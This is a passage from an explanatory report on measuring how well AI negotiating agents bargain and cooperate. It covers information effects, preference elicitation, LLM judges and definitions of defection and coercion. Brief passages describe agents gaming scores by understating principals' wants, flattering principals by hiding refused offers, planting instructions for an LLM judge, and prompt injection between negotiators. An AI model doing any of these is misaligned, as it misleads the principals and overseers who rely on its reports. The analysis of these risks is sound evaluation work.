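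In markets where B had the greater opportunity to make extractive counteroffers, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. B's gains rose by 11.1% of the maximum total and A's fell by 22.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 also made extractive counteroffers, but exact values improved its proposals enough to leave both sides better off. Its score was much lower to begin with, so exact values could help it more.

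In the auctions, the agents almost always formed the right pairs. Candidate quality stayed above 99% for every model, so nearly all the losses came from buyers bidding less than sellers asked. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 30. Even if both know this, the buyer may bid 35 and the seller may ask 75, and they don't trade. The theorem doesn't apply because neither value is private. Knowing both values removes the agents' uncertainty about whether to trade but creates a conflict over how to divide the gains. The loss was largest where the potential gains were large.

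Price haggling shows both effects. With four messages, full information raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93%, but the average Nash score of its deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. With only two messages, one side makes an offer and the other can only accept or reject it, so the order of moves mattered a great deal. Fully informed GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. Knowing the other side's limit is most valuable to the side that can make the last credible demand. For most models, though, longer talks made fully informed deals more even.

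Full information helped more when good deals were harder to find. With ten resources instead of two, it improved the best offer for all ten models and the final outcome for nine, while GPT-6 Sol's outcome barely changed. GPT-5.1's gains rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. A plausible explanation is that a simple ranking is enough to find a good swap with two resources but not with ten. These results come from only six basic markets, each played with the resource names both ways round.

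Adding a mediator also reversed the result. The researchers had a third copy of the model propose a trade that maximised joint gains, which both agents could accept or reject. Across the four models tested, the mediator came close to the maximum with exact values, whereas direct negotiation in the same markets did better with coarse information. The exact values helped the mediator find a good trade, and it had no reason to use them to extract value from the agents. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the researchers gave the mediator the true values. A real mediator would have to ask the agents for their values, and they could misreport them.

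The results also depend on the instructions. The prompt for resource swaps told agents not to accept an offer merely because it benefited them, and to look for a better counteroffer, so some of the extraction came from following instructions. The models also ran at low reasoning effort, and with more reasoning they might have foreseen that their prices wouldn't meet. In the auction, full information lowered joint gains by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points in all six pairings of four different models, which is some evidence that the result isn't specific to models facing their own copies.

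### Training agents that can't see the other side's limit

Bergemann and colleagues also tested whether training could make two small models, the 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, better at bargaining with hidden limits. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They then practised against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results.

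The two stages had opposite effects. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains in the deals they closed, but in most cases they also closed fewer deals. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% as a buyer and from 32.5% to 60.6% as a seller. The 14B seller closed 97.3% of worthwhile deals before training and only 49.3% after imitation. Reinforcement learning raised that to 99.0%, but the seller's share of the gains fell back to 40.2%, close to its level before training.

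The 14B imitating seller lost deals because it held out too often, and private information can't account for those losses. For an item with past prices between $50 and $100, the seller's limit was drawn from $30 to $45 and the buyer's from $20 to $105. A fixed price of $45 would capture about 98% of the full-information gains, so the ceiling under private information is far above the 84% of the evenly spread case.

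Reinforcement learning improved this seller's results, although Bergemann and colleagues describe it as eroding the gains from imitation. After imitation, the seller's share was at most 68% in any price range and half of the deals were lost, so it collected no more than about 34% of the available gains. After reinforcement learning, it collected about 40%, and the buyers also got far more, because twice as many deals went through. The 8B buyer is a better example of erosion, since its share fell from 40.8% back to 20.4%.

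Reinforcement learning also made the smaller model more likely to break its own limit than it had been after imitation training. Before any of this training, the 8B seller made a deal in 4.0% of negotiations with GPT-4.1 where no worthwhile deal existed. Imitation cut this rate to 0.5%, and reinforcement learning raised it back to 4.0%. Against o3-mini, which was not used in training, the rate reached 6.5%. The 14B seller's rate never exceeded 0.25%. Bergemann and colleagues trace the problem to the reward, which gave the model zero for the outcome both when it rightly walked away and when it sold at a loss. They suggest an explicit penalty for deals that break the agent's limit, so that a bad deal scores worse than no deal.

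## Measuring deals when nobody knows the true preferences

Most real negotiations have no payoff table. The buyer in the computing contract has a launch date and a budget, but nobody at the firm has written down that fast delivery is worth 60. The agent has to infer that value from what the buyer's manager tells it, and anyone who later wants to score the deal has to infer it from less information.

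### Where preferences get lost

Gaps can arise between what the principal wants and what it tells its agent, between what it tells the agent and what the agent understands, and between what the agent understands and what it tells the other side. Shahidi and colleagues call the causes of the first two gaps the principal's *articulation limits* and the agent's *synthesis limits*. The third gap is often deliberate, since a negotiator who reveals how much it wants something may have to pay more for it.

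*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives an example of the first gap. A traveller asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and it buys a nonrefundable ticket with a very long layover. The agent did exactly what she asked, but she had not thought to rule out the layover. Shahidi and colleagues expect such problems to grow with the number of things a person cares about. A house seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, while a buyer may care about the commute, the schools, the layout and many other things.

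All three gaps can produce the same transcript. Suppose agent A tells the supplier that fast delivery is worth only 15 to the buyer. The manager may have forgotten to mention the launch, A may have misread a remark about it, or A may be bluffing. The buyer would need a better interview in the first case and a better model in the second. In the third case, there may be nothing to fix, because bluffing may be part of A's job.

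### An efficiency score built on reports

Suppose an evaluator takes A's figure of 15 at face value and has accurate figures for everything else.

| Package | True surplus (A, B) | Reported surplus (A, B) | True efficiency score | Score from reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | (80, 60) | (35, 60) | 100% | 95% |
| Fast delivery and long term | (70, 50) | (25, 50) | 86% | 75% |
| Fast delivery and northern site | (90, 10) | (45, 10) | 71% | 55% |
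| Long term and northern site | (20, 80) | (20, 80) | 71% | 100% |
| Northern site | (30, 30) | (30, 30) | 43% | 60% |

A long term with the northern site now looks perfect, although it captures 71% of the available value and leaves the buyer with 20 instead of 80. The Pareto test doesn't reveal the mistake, because that package really is efficient. The test can also pass an inefficient package. If A wrongly believed that moving to the northern site would leave the buyer 5 worse off, fast delivery with a long term would pass on the reported figures, even though adding the site would give each firm 10 more.

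Some errors matter less. Fast delivery costs the supplier 20, so all three changes remain the best package as long as its reported value is above 20. A report of 25 would be badly wrong but would still lead to the right deal. An evaluator with limited time should therefore concentrate on terms whose reported value to one side is close to their reported cost to the other.

Scoring on reports also gives agents a bad incentive. An agent that failed to get fast delivery can improve its score by recording that its principal never cared much about speed. Training agents on such scores could make them good at understating what their principals want.

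### Rankings and interviews

The most direct remedy is to ask the principals. If both firms rank the eight packages, an evaluator can apply the Pareto test without other figures. But rankings don't show how strongly each firm prefers one package to another. The buyer would rank the packages in the same order if fast delivery were worth 25 instead of 60, but a long term with the northern site would then score 95% instead of 71%.

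To learn how strong a preference is, the evaluator has to ask for amounts, and people don't always report those carefully or honestly. Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a solution in 1964. A person states the most she would pay for something, a random draw sets the price, and she buys at that price if it is no higher than her figure. She has no reason to misstate her maximum, because a lower figure could lose her a purchase she wanted and a higher one could commit her to a purchase she didn't want. This works well for something like a mug, but a company is unlikely to let a random draw decide whether it signs a supply contract.

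Anthropic used both interviews and rankings in Project Swap, a book-trading experiment in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded based on those chats. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's own ranking agreed with the person's on 61% of pairs.

An agent that ranked the books at random would agree with its principal on 50% of pairs on average, though 61% may still be, as Anthropic says, surprisingly good for such a short conversation. Ten books make 45 pairs, and a random ranking gets at least 28 of them (62%) right about one time in five. A score of 61% is therefore hard to tell from guessing for any single employee, but as an average over some 200 people it is clearly better than chance. If the agents' errors resemble random noise, the book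 an agent ranks first would on average be only about its principal's fourth favourite.

The separate ranking also lets evaluators identify what went wrong. When somebody ends up with a dull book, the agent may have traded badly, or it may have traded well for a book it wrongly believed the person wanted. Using the ranking, Anthropic traced the market's shortfall mostly to the second problem. An evaluator who had only the agents' beliefs would have overestimated how well the market worked.

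Rerunning every trading floor dozens of times showed that the choice of model mattered more than telling agents to be ruthless. The reruns made this comparison more precise, but they didn't add any new people. The participants all worked for the company that made the agents, every agent ran on Claude, and only a summer read was at stake. A ranking made in advance also doesn't prove which book a person would have enjoyed most.

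Interviews and rankings are easy to manipulate if the answers have consequences. A participant who knows that everyone wants the same novel may rank her second choice last to suggest that she won't accept anything else. An agent that conducts its own interview can ask leading questions, such as whether any thriller would be fine, to make its goal easier to meet. It is safer for someone else to collect the ranking before the talks and keep it from the agent.

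### Choices between deals

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose more than what they say. Suppose the buyer's manager would pay an extra $50,000 for fast delivery, but not an extra $70,000. Fast delivery is then worth between $50,000 and $70,000 to the firm. If we know only that the value is between 0 and $100,000, five such questions, each halving the remaining range, narrow it to a range about $3,000 wide. This requires the manager to answer consistently.

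Ellis and Huang tested whether choices are a better guide for an AI agent than written instructions. Their participants chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote a prompt describing how they liked to choose. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices and another received the prompt. Each copy then predicted what the participant would choose in 13 new pairs. Either copy's decisions could determine the participant's bonus, so participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously.

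The copy given the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given the prompt was right 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference between the copies is small but statistically significant across the 267 participants. Predictions from just two choices were as accurate as those from the written prompt. When an AI in the participants' position wrote the prompts instead, the predictions were about as good as those from the full set of choices, which suggests that the information can be put into words but people find it hard to do.

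The results also varied a lot between participants. Choices worked better for about half of them, the prompt worked better for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. People whose choices often departed from standard expected-utility theory were harder to predict by either method, especially from what they wrote. Participants could also decide which copy should act for them, but they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance. This is a problem for any plan to let principals choose how to instruct their agents. Ellis and Huang got similar results with GPT-5.4, except that it followed the written instructions less often than Claude did when they conflicted with the choices.

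No method would have predicted every choice. Some of the harder lotteries came from a 2017 experiment in which Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions several times, and most people changed at least one answer. If a manager would choose differently tomorrow, the "true" value of fast delivery is a range. Collecting 13 choices between small lotteries is also much easier than collecting 13 between supply contracts, and a preference about gambling for a few dollars may reveal little about delivery dates.

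People's choices can misrepresent their preferences when they know how others will use those choices. A manager who expects the supplier's agent to see her answers has a reason to refuse fast delivery at $50,000. Ellis and Huang did not tell participants that their later choices would serve as the benchmark, because some might then have tried to make those choices match their own prompts. An agent that selects the options can also steer the result, for example by showing the northern site only with slow delivery.

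### Bounds from offers and refusals

Often the only evidence of people's preferences is the choices they made in the negotiation. If a dealer sells a car for $9,000, keeping it was worth at most that much to the dealer, and if the dealer walks away from $9,000 for good, keeping it was worth at least that much. A counteroffer of $9,500 is harder to interpret, because a dealer who would accept $8,500 might also make it.

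Failed talks are particularly hard to score because a buyer and a seller who part without a deal may have missed a worthwhile trade, or there may have been none to make. VoxEU's *The losses from failed negotiations* explains that nearly all empirical studies of real bargaining have avoided this problem by assuming that bargaining is efficient. Many use a form of Nash's model in which people start talks only if there is something to gain, so these studies could not have found a missed deal.

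In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) dropped that assumption and studied about 265,000 negotiations over used cars in the American wholesale market. The seller sets a secret reserve price, and dealers bid. If the bidding stops below the reserve, the seller and the highest bidder take turns making offers.

Such data limit the possible values. Suppose 100 sellers of similar cars each learn that the bidding stopped at $9,000, and 40 accept, 15 walk away and 45 make a counteroffer. The 40 who accepted must value the car at $9,000 or less, and the 15 who left must value it at $9,000 or more, so between 40% and 85% of the sellers value it at $9,000 or less. The bidding stops at different prices in different auctions, so an analyst can repeat the calculation at many prices and draw upper and lower curves for the share of sellers who value the car at or below each price. The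 bids provide similar information about buyers. From the buyers' and sellers' values, the analyst can estimate how many pairs had something to gain from a trade and compare that with how many traded.

Larsen found that in more than half of the failed negotiations, a deal would have benefited both sides. The losses were 12–23% of the available gains. The negotiators were experienced car dealers, so an AI agent that missed a tenth of the gains in a similar market would be doing well. In the first version of the study, which covered 270,000 negotiations, Larsen estimated that the dealers achieved 80–91% of the gains possible under the best procedure given private information. In the published version, he found that private information alone would have caused only a small loss, so most of the loss must have another cause.

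The width of such a range depends on what the analyst assumes. In *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, Freyberger and Larsen analyze eBay negotiations by first assuming only that people accept and refuse offers rationally. They then add stronger assumptions, such as that people who value an item more never make lower offers. With stronger assumptions, the analyst can use the 45 counteroffers to narrow the range, but the range will be wrong if people don't behave as assumed.

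Larsen and Zhang (2021) learn more from the secret reserve price by treating it as a choice from a menu. Suppose a low reserve sells the car 80% of the time and brings in $7,600 on average, counting failures as zero, while a high reserve sells it 70% of the time and brings in $6,800. The low reserve brings in $800 more and raises the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points, which works out to $8,000 per additional car sold. A seller who chooses the high reserve must therefore value the car at more than $8,000. With many possible reserves instead of two, the analyst can estimate the value closely. Larsen and Zhang use the method to measure bargaining power, defined as the share a party gets of what it would have earned by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Dealers buying cars had about as much power as sellers on average, but manufacturers selling cars had much more.

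These methods assume that whoever accepts or refuses an offer knows its own interests, so applying them to AI agents without changes would be risky. In the negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues describe, the seller's agent refused 26 for an item that cost it 22.4. An analyst would wrongly infer a cost of at least 26 and might conclude that no deal was possible. Even a careful agent's behaviour reveals only what the agent believes. When an agent in Project Deal bought a duplicate snowboard, that was not evidence that its principal valued a second one.

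The methods also need thousands of similar negotiations, which a marketplace may have but two firms with one computing contract do not. But a company that makes thousands of deals may notice that others are studying its refusals. It could then have its agent turn down some acceptable prices early on, taking the losses so that it looks tough in later negotiations.

### Offering a better deal afterwards

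In 1985 Howard Raiffa suggested a way to look for missed gains in a single negotiation. Once the parties have signed a deal, they describe their preferences in confidence to a third party, who proposes a different deal. If both prefer it, they switch, but either can refuse and keep the original. Raiffa called the new deal a *post-settlement settlement*.

Suppose the two firms have agreed on fast delivery and a long term, which gives them (70, 50). The third party suggests adding the northern site, and both firms accept. An evaluator can then conclude that the original deal was inefficient, even without knowing that the site was worth 10 to each firm. Acceptance by the principals is better evidence than acceptance by their agents, who may share whatever misunderstanding led to the first deal.

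A refusal is much weaker evidence, because the third party may have proposed the wrong package or one firm may be hoping for a better offer. Starting from (90, 10), no package would satisfy both firms, so the test detects no problem even though the joint surplus is 40 below the maximum. If the firms can pay each other, the third party can propose all three changes with a side payment to the buyer, and both firms should accept.

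Human mediators are expensive, which limits how often anyone can run the test. A program could try dozens of proposals on every contract, and each accepted proposal would put a lower bound on how much the agents had missed. But the proposals have to be easy to assess, because a manager who is tired by the twentieth revision may approve it without reading it.

The test can also change the negotiation it is supposed to measure. Suppose the firms can pay each other and know that a third party will later find the best package and split any extra gains equally. If they first sign (90, 10), they will end up with (110, 30). If they first sign (20, 80), they will end up with (40, 100). The agents then have little reason to look for a good package themselves, but a strong reason to fight over how the first one splits the gains. If developers grade agents on how few improvements the third party finds,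 the agents can score well by refusing everything it proposes.

### Asking people whether they are satisfied

Some of what people value in a negotiation never appears in the terms of the deal. In 2006 Jared Curhan, Hillary Anger Elfenbein and Heng Xu published the *Subjective Value Inventory*, a 16-question survey of how negotiators feel about the outcome, themselves, the process and the relationship. Curhan, Elfenbein and Gavin Kilduff reported in 2009 that people who felt better about negotiating their job offers were more satisfied with their jobs a year later, while the economic value of the offer did not predict satisfaction.

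But satisfaction depends on what people expected. Adam Galinsky and colleagues found in 2002 that negotiators who focused on an ambitious target got better deals than those who focused on their minimum, but felt worse about them. The buyer in the computing contract might be delighted with 20 if it believed that fast delivery was impossible. Answers to questions about the process and about oneself are also harder to interpret when an AI agent negotiated, because the principal may know about the negotiation only from the agent's account.

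Project Deal shows how much satisfaction can differ from results. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of the 69 employees for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then traded in four parallel markets. In the one that counted, which produced the 186 deals, all the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In two of the others, each person had a 50% chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, and nobody knew that the models differed.

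People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals than they did with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. These price differences only moved money between colleagues. The extra deals may have raised the total gains, although some could have replaced deals that other people's agents would have made.

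The participants gave little sign of noticing the difference. They scored the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where a low score meant that one side had been treated unfairly and a high score meant that the other side had. Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's averaged 4.06. Anthropic points out the uncomfortable implication that people with weaker agents may lose out without realising it.

I think the survey supports this less firmly than it first appears to. The scale has unfairness at both ends, so a batch of deals rated half 1 and half 7 has the same average as a batch all rated 4. If one end stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, the advantages of an agent that got good terms in both roles would cancel out in the average. Reporting how far the ratings were from 4 would be more informative. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, and Opus led by 0.22 points on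 that seven-point scale. That gap could be chance, but with so few people, the data fit anything from a disadvantage of about 0.3 to an advantage of about 0.7, so the participants may have noticed a slight difference.

The sample is also not typical. The participants were coworkers who volunteered and received $100 each to trade with. Of the 69, 61 started the survey and 52 finished it, and those who were bored or annoyed may have been more likely to stop. When Anthropic asked whether they would pay for such a service, 46% said yes, which is encouraging, but saying yes did not commit them to paying.

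Project Deal also shows that looking only at sale prices can make a bargaining style seem effective when the sellers had simply set higher asking prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item. But their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and could have been chance.

An agent can raise its principal's satisfaction without improving the deal. It can warn the principal to expect very little, leave out the offers it turned down, or describe an ordinary concession as a hard-won victory. A company that paid for its agents according to customer ratings would encourage all three, so it should at least show customers the offers their agent refused.

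### A language model as judge

Finally, an evaluator can give the transcript to a language model and ask whether the deal was good for both sides. This is cheap and works for any kind of contract. The model can check that the final terms match what the agents agreed, or point out that nobody asked about the northern site. But it has no access to the principals' preferences, so it has to infer their values from what their agents said. If A claims that delivery speed hardly matters and the agents then settle amicably on a long term and the northern site, nothing in the transcript would show that the buyer lost 60.

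Such guesses are often wrong. The outside reader in the experiment by Li and colleagues tended to assume the negotiators shared its priorities. A judge with no stake in the deal might do better, but it would still make assumptions about what buyers and suppliers usually want. Lianmin Zheng and colleagues reported in 2023 that models used as judges tended to prefer longer answers and could be swayed by the order of the answers. Newer models may be less prone to this, and an evaluator can test for the order effect by reversing the order.

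A sensible precaution is to test the judge first on negotiations with known payoffs. If it rates (20, 80) as highly as (80, 60) when A has hidden the value of fast delivery, its ratings of real contracts deserve little weight. Passing the test is reassuring only while the agents aren't aiming for high scores from the judge. Once developers train agents on those scores, the agents may learn to fill their messages with remarks about shared success, or even to include text meant to instruct the judge. Giving the judge each principal's private account of what it wanted would help more than a better prompt, provided someone collected those accounts before the negotiation began.

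## Telling cooperative conduct from a good outcome

Even an evaluator who knows exactly what a deal is worth to each side can't tell from the deal how the agents behaved. Suppose A and B agree on all three changes to the computing contract. This deal gives (80, 60) and has an efficiency score of 100%, however they reached it. They may have explained their priorities and worked out the best package together. A may instead have demanded (90, 10) throughout and settled only because B refused anything below 60. Or A may have misread its score sheet and accepted B's first offer, which happened to be good.

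A poor result is just as ambiguous about whether A cooperated. If B accepts nothing below 80, A can get at most 20 for its principal. Even if A was honest and suggested every good package, the efficiency score is then 71%, or zero if B walks out.

Running an agent against many counterparts averages out luck, but the results still don't separate skill from willingness to cooperate. *Beyond the high score* (2025) tries to separate them for entries to a contest based on Melting Pot, a collection of simulated games for groups of agents. The researchers inferred each entry's cooperative abilities from its pattern of results across games. Some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities, and the top entries did best in games that didn't require cooperation. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) point out in *Who is Helping Whom?* that most research on teams of people and AI similarly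 reports only how well the team did its task. They propose measuring how much the partners depend on each other's actions.

### Comparing an agent with a selfish one

*Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning* (Barnett, Wantlin and Adams, 2026) compares what an agent caused with what a purely self-interested agent would have caused in its place. The method holds the other agents' behaviour fixed, so finding the selfish course of action becomes a single-agent planning problem. The evaluator chooses how far ahead and how widely to count the effects.

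In a simple version for negotiation, an agent's score is the joint surplus it helped produce minus the joint surplus when a selfish agent takes its place. Suppose A makes one final offer, and B accepts any package that meets its minimum.

| B's minimum | Selfish offer | Score for offering (80, 60) | Score for offering (20, 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (90, 10) | +40 | 0 |
| 60 | (80, 60) | 0 | −40 |
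| 80 | (20, 80) | −100, because B refuses | 0 |

If B would accept 10, a selfish agent would offer (90, 10). By offering (80, 60) instead, A gives up 10 and raises the total by 40. The same offer scores 0 if B's minimum is 60, because a selfish agent would have made it too. Offering (20, 80) when B would accept 10 also scores 0. A's principal gets 70 less than under the selfish offer, but the total is no higher, so this concession doesn't count as cooperation.

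The −100 is unfair to A, which made a reasonable offer without knowing B's minimum, while the selfish stand-in in the table does know it. If the stand-in knew only that the three minimums were equally likely, it would expect 30 from offering (90, 10), 53 from (80, 60) and 20 from (20, 80). It would therefore also offer (80, 60), and A would score 0 however B responded. An evaluator using this kind of measure should give the stand-in only the information the real agent had.

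The credit an agent gets also depends on the time horizon. Suppose B's minimum is 10, but B will sign further contracts only if the previous one gave it at least 60. Three offers of (80, 60) earn A a credit of 40 each if we judge them separately, but only 40 in total if we judge them together, because a selfish agent would also have made the first two to keep B as a supplier. A long horizon thus gives little credit for generosity that benefits the agent later, which seems right if we want to know whether an agent would behave well when it had nothing to gain.

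Applying the measure requires knowing how the counterpart would have responded to a different offer. An experimenter can find out by rerunning a saved model, but that isn't possible with a real supplier. The simple version also still needs a common unit, and it ignores how the agent got its result. A would score the same whether it reached (80, 60) honestly, by lying, or because it added up its own points wrongly.

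Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg argue in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making* that whether one person helped another depends on both the person's intention and the difference the action made. Counterfactual planning addresses only the difference. An evaluator would need other evidence of intention, such as the agent's private reasoning or its behaviour when helping would leave it much worse off.

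### Defining defection

It may be easier to define uncooperative behaviour. In game theory, to defect is roughly to gain at the group's expense. To make this precise, let s be what all the parties are currently set to do, and let P_j be party j's payoff. If party i switches to action a while the others carry on as before, the switch is a defection when both of these hold:

- P_i(a, s) > P_i(s), so party i gains.
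- Σ α_j P_j(a, s) < Σ α_j P_j(s), so the weighted total falls.

The α's are weights saying how much each party's payoff counts.

Suppose the agents are about to sign (80, 60), and A finds that it can get (90, 10) instead. If both agents' payoffs are weighted equally, switching is a defection, because A gains 10 while the total falls by 40. The extractive counteroffers that fully informed models made in resource swaps fit the same description. A Pareto improvement is never a defection. Neither is moving from (20, 80) to (80, 60), which raises the total by 40 even though the supplier loses 20.

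Under this definition, no price can be a defection as long as the sale goes through, because the total is the same at every price. A buyer who invents a rival offer and gets the folding bike for $10 less has not defected, even though PieArena's lie rates suggest that some models lie most in price negotiations. A bluff that puts the sale at risk does count as a defection. Suppose an even split would give each side $25, while a bluff would get the buyer $40 with a probability of 80% and end the talks otherwise. Bluffing raises the buyer's expected gain from $25 to $32 but lowers the expected total from $50 to $40.

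The result also depends on the weights. If a unit of the supplier's surplus counts for less than a fifth of a unit of the buyer's, switching to (90, 10) is no longer a defection. A's developers could therefore excuse almost any demand by claiming that their customer's needs are more urgent. The definition also depends on what the parties were already going to do. If the bike's seller insists on $80 and the buyer insists on $30, neither can gain by giving way alone, so neither is defecting, even though together they lose the whole $50.

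People who disagree about fairness can also disagree about who is defecting. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation had the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams play 100 rounds of the game later called the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation paid Williams a cent a round and Alchian half a cent. Their running notes show that Alchian thought he should be allowed to defect now and then to even things up. Williams considered steady cooperation the obvious solution and defected to punish Alchian. A count of defections would not show that each player thought he was being reasonable.

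Evaluators can instead check, without choosing weights, whether an agent stuck to terms when it knew that others would be better for both sides. A fails if it can see that both firms would like the northern site but keeps quiet so that it can "concede" the site later. It passes if it argues hard for (90, 10), because that package is efficient. This test separates wasteful behaviour from tough bargaining, but the evaluator has to know what the agent believed.

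### Coercion and exploitation

Neither counterfactual planning nor the definition of defection counts threats or lies as wrong in themselves. The philosopher Salomone-Sehr argues in *Cooperation* that our everyday idea of cooperation rules out some threats and lies. On this account, people cooperate when their activities interlock to serve a common purpose and none of them undermines, or tries to undermine, another's agency as part of the activity. Two boxers in a clinch constantly respond to each other, but they don't cooperate, because each is trying to frustrate the other. Prisoners of war who build a bridge for their captors work to a common plan, but they aren't cooperating with the captors, who are forcing them to work.

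By this standard, an arrangement can benefit both parties without being cooperative, as when an exploited worker is better off than someone with no job. The parties also don't have to want the same thing. Employees on an assembly line can cooperate without caring about the firm's profits or even knowing what their work contributes. The standard therefore suits negotiation, where two agents can work out a contract together while hoping for different terms.

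Because attempts count, the transcript matters even when the outcome is fine. If the supplier threatens to shut down the buyer's systems, the buyer ignores the threat, and they sign (80, 60), the supplier has still failed Salomone-Sehr's condition. AI agents can also fail it through prompt injection, in which one party writes text that another party's model treats as an instruction. The model may then reveal its limit or accept bad terms. Vaccaro and colleagues list prompt injection among the AI-specific strategies that worked in their competition and that negotiation theory doesn't fully explain. A program that scores only the signed deal would record a successful injection as skilful bargaining.

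Exploitation is harder to recognise than coercion. In one of Salomone-Sehr's examples, two footballers can score only if at least one of them holds back. Azealia does, so Bryn takes most of the glory. Salomone-Sehr denies that they are cooperating, because Bryn takes advantage of Azealia's restraint. An agent that gets the better deal because its flexible counterpart accepts its standard of fairness somewhat resembles Bryn, but its developers could say that it only proposed terms that met that standard. The theory gives no threshold at which a hard bargain becomes exploitation, so a benchmark's designers would have to write their own list of forbidden acts and leave other cases to judgement.

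### Similar totals from different behaviour

The chip-trading experiment in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* shows that total gains can be a poor guide to how players bargained. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour in the game. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for every other colour. Each player proposes three trades. The researchers paid the 216 human players according to their gains, then replayed the same games with groups consisting only of language models.

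GPT-4o and the human players captured similar shares of the best possible total but bargained differently. GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a lot for the other side, and its copies usually accepted them. The human players made offers that looked fairer, but other people rejected those offers more often.

Suppose, for example, that a seller values blue chips at 20 cents and a buyer values them at 90.

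| Offer by the seller | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 blue for 10 green | $3.00 | $4.00 |
| 9 blue for 10 green | $3.20 | $3.10 |
| 6 blue for 10 green | $3.80 | $0.40 |

The first offer is generous, the second is nearly even, and the third is aggressive, as the custom Bayesian agents' offers tended to be. The third is also the most likely to be refused, because anyone who values blue chips at less than 83 cents would lose by accepting it.

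The models' generosity may reflect a lack of bargaining skill rather than cooperation, since the two in the main comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024 and may have been poor at claiming money for themselves. Groups also never mixed people with models, so we can't tell how the models' accommodating offers would have fared against a hard bargainer.

Smithline and colleagues did include hard bargainers. In their study, agents bargained over how to divide sets of items that each side valued differently. The bargainers were nine language model variants, agents trained by reinforcement learning, and some simple rule-following programs. The researchers then analysed the results as a *meta-game*, in which each player's only choice is which agent bargains for them.

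Researchers usually run every pairing of agents many times, enter the average payoffs in a table, and look for an equilibrium mixture of agents. For example, the choice might be between a flexible agent and a tough one.

| Agent sent | Payoff against flexible | Payoff against tough |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 7 | 3 |
| Tough | 9 | 0 |

In equilibrium, 60% of players send the flexible agent and 40% send the tough one, and both agents earn 5.4 on average. An agent's *regret* is how much less it earns against this mixture than the best available agent would. A third agent that earned 6 against the flexible agent and 2 against the tough one would average 4.4, so its regret would be 1. *Welfare* is the sum of the two players' payoffs. It averages 10.8 per pair in equilibrium, compared with 14 if everybody sent the flexible agent. Scoring agents against an equilibrium mixture prevents a weak model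 from looking good just because the experimenter chose weak opponents.

Smithline and colleagues also measured fairness by *envy-freeness*. A division is envy-free if neither side would rather have the other's items than its own. Each side compares the bundles by its own values, so the measure doesn't need a common unit. Envy can be unavoidable when items are indivisible, so researchers often use envy-freeness up to one item, which requires that any envy disappear once some single item is removed from the other side's bundle. This test can be very lenient. If one person gets a bike and the other gets a lamp, the division passes however much better the bike is.

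OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness, and they were also the hardest to exploit. At least among these older models, an agent didn't have to be exploitable to produce good results for both sides. A rigid strategy called Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. Agents that seem equally accommodating with each other may therefore behave very differently against an opponent that won't compromise. More strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes, so some of the bad divisions probably came from incompetence, which an evaluator could easily mistake for selfishness.

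Better models won't necessarily treat their counterparts more kindly. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models in over 5,000 games about dividing items, negotiating treaties and setting a shared budget. More capable agents raised joint efficiency, but they also extracted more from weaker agents. Differences in ability did the least harm in the treaty game. A firm that upgrades its agent may therefore create more value and still leave its trading partner worse off than before.

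### Warmth and dominance

Prompts are more direct evidence about conduct, because they record what someone told an agent to do. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. GPT-4.5 then rated each prompt from 0 to 100 on how strongly it emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness, sympathy and an understanding of other people's needs.

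In the deals they reached, warmer agents claimed less value and more dominant agents claimed more. But warmer agents earned more points overall in the tenancy and job-offer cases because they reached more deals. In a hypothetical example, an agent that gets 60 points in 80% of its negotiations and zero in the rest averages 48, while one that gets 55 points in 95% of them averages about 52. A manager who looked only at signed contracts would wrongly conclude that warmth reduced the firm's earnings.

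In a survey, AI counterparts also reported feeling better about negotiating with warm agents. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with ratings from people, so one accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. This makes AI ratings useful as a first check, but not as a substitute for asking people.

Warmth is also different from cooperation. An agent can be charming while it invents a rival quote, or keep every promise while being blunt. The ratings describe the prompts rather than the agents' behaviour, and people who wrote warm prompts may also have known more about negotiation and given better advice in other ways. Comparing prompts that are identical except for the warm passages would show how much of the difference comes from warmth itself.

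### Testing one property at a time

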